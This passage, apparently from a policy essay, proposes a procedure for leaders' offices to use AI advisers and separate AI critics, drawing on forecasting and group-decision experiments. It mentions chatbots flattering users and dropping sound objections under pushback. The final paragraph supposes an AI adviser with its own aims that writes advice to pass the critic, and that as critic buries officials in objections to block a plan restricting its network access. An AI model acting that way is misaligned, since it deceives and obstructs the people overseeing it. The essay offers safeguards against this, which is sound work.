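This is good evidence that an AI can improve a discussion without recommending anything, but it doesn't show that the devil's advocacy caused the improvement. The summaries or prompts may have mattered more. A group also counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the groups with AI were much more likely to agree on some candidate. Part of the gain may therefore come from persuading the last holdout. The task was also easier than a real cabinet's, because the members didn't all start out favouring the same wrong candidate.

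Forecasting research has studied AI advisers more than AI critics. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. Two stronger models improved accuracy by 24 to 28% compared with a weaker model that offered no forecasts. One of the two helped even though it was instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often such events usually happen. Talking a forecast through may therefore be useful even when the other party is wrong. However, a single odd question had a large effect on these figures.

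### A procedure for a leader's office

An office could combine these findings in five steps:

1. Before anyone opens a chatbot, each adviser writes down a preferred option, its chance of success and the main reason for it.
2. An aide puts a neutral question to the advising model, without saying who favours what, and keeps every answer.
3. The aide gives the resulting advice to a different model in a new conversation, along with any evidence against it. The aide asks for the three strongest objections and how likely each is to sink the plan.
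4. A named official with the power to delay the decision answers each objection in writing. The official changes the plan, gives a reason for rejecting the objection or orders someone to find out more.
5. The office records forecasts that events will settle within months, and later scores the advisers and both models.

Neutral wording has the best evidence, which comes from the UK AI Security Institute's experiment. Writing judgements down first has only indirect support. Teams do better when their members start out disagreeing, and a written record preserves disagreement that a shared chatbot might remove. But every group in the experiments of Chiang and of Córdova recorded individual judgements first, so we can't tell from them whether it helps. Córdova and colleagues also cite research in which learning other people's preferences made group decisions worse, so it is probably better to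 circulate reasons and facts before verdicts.

The experiment on reoffending gives some support to having a separate critic challenge the AI's answer. It also suggests that the critic should do so before the cabinet adopts that answer as its own.

No experiment here tests whether requiring someone to answer the critique helps. The argument for it relies on cases where no answer was required. The Israeli warnings reached the right people, but nobody had to reply to them, and the seniors in Lee's experiment could ignore the AI without penalty.

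Scoring forecasts reveals overconfidence slowly, because a reliable comparison of two advisers can take about 300 outcomes from each. If an office recorded each adviser's forecasts on 25 small questions a month, such as whether a port will reopen by March, it would reach that number in a year.

AlgorithmWatch's June 2026 guidelines for officials, *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* by Helming and Marsh, recommend a similar routine. One person is responsible for each piece of work that a chatbot has influenced, and another checks it. The responsible person keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what the team accepted and what other framings of the problem the team considered. That person also checks for flattery by varying the concern or audience stated in a question.

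The guidelines include an invented example in which an official drafts a brief on traffic congestion. He lists the people affected before using the chatbot and marks everything he adds afterwards. His manager still concludes that the chatbot may have influenced the shortlist too much. The manager could reach this conclusion only because the official had kept that record. Helming and Marsh report no test of whether offices that follow the guidelines make better decisions.

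All this takes time that a crisis may not allow. An office with an hour to decide could still collect written judgements and one set of objections, which take only minutes.

### How a critic can fail

A leader can argue an AI critic out of a sound objection. Chatbots often give way when users push back, and a critic will too unless its developers have trained it to hold firm. If each challenge made it drop 30% of its remaining sound objections, only about a third would be left after three challenges. The aide should therefore send the first version of the critique to everyone in the meeting before the leader replies. A leader can also switch the critic off by changing a setting, whereas Israel's unit declined over decades.

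A critic that objects to everything is easy to ignore, so in the third step it grades its objections by severity. Suppose it calls an objection grave for 70% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. If half of all plans are bad, a grave objection raises the chance that a plan is bad to 78%, and the absence of one lowers it to 27%. Without grades, its objections would leave the chance at 50%. The grades are useful only if the office checks them against results.

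Organised dissent can also help a leader justify a decision that the criticism did not change. George Ball, a senior State Department official, sincerely opposed the escalation in Vietnam, and the Johnson administration made him its devil's advocate. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, wrote in 1968 that this let everyone feel good. Ball had spoken up and his colleagues had listened, but the escalation continued. A president could use an AI critic the same way, by announcing that it had tested the plan. Worse, Nemeth's results suggest that hearing an assigned critic could leave people with more arguments for what they already wanted.

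The written answers make it easier to tell whether an office seriously considers the critiques it receives. If one critique in ten deserved a change of plan, the chance that none of 50 did would be about 0.5%. An office that changed nothing after 50 critiques is almost certainly not considering them seriously, or has a useless critic.

The critic may also share the adviser's blind spots. Suppose the adviser is wrong about 20 plans in 100, and the critic catches 70% of the errors outside its own blind spots. Then 6 bad recommendations get through if the critic shares none of the adviser's blind spots, and 13 if it shares half. An office can estimate the overlap by testing both models on its own past plans, preferably unpublished ones that cannot have been covered in either model's training data.

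An AI adviser with aims of its own would be the hardest case, because it could learn what the critic usually attacks and write its advice to pass. Such an AI could also do harm as the critic, because people expect a critic to object. If it wanted to stop a plan to restrict its access to government networks, it could raise so many plausible objections that the official who had to answer them might give up. The office should choose the critic without asking the adviser, change critics without notice, and never let either model summarise what the other wrote.
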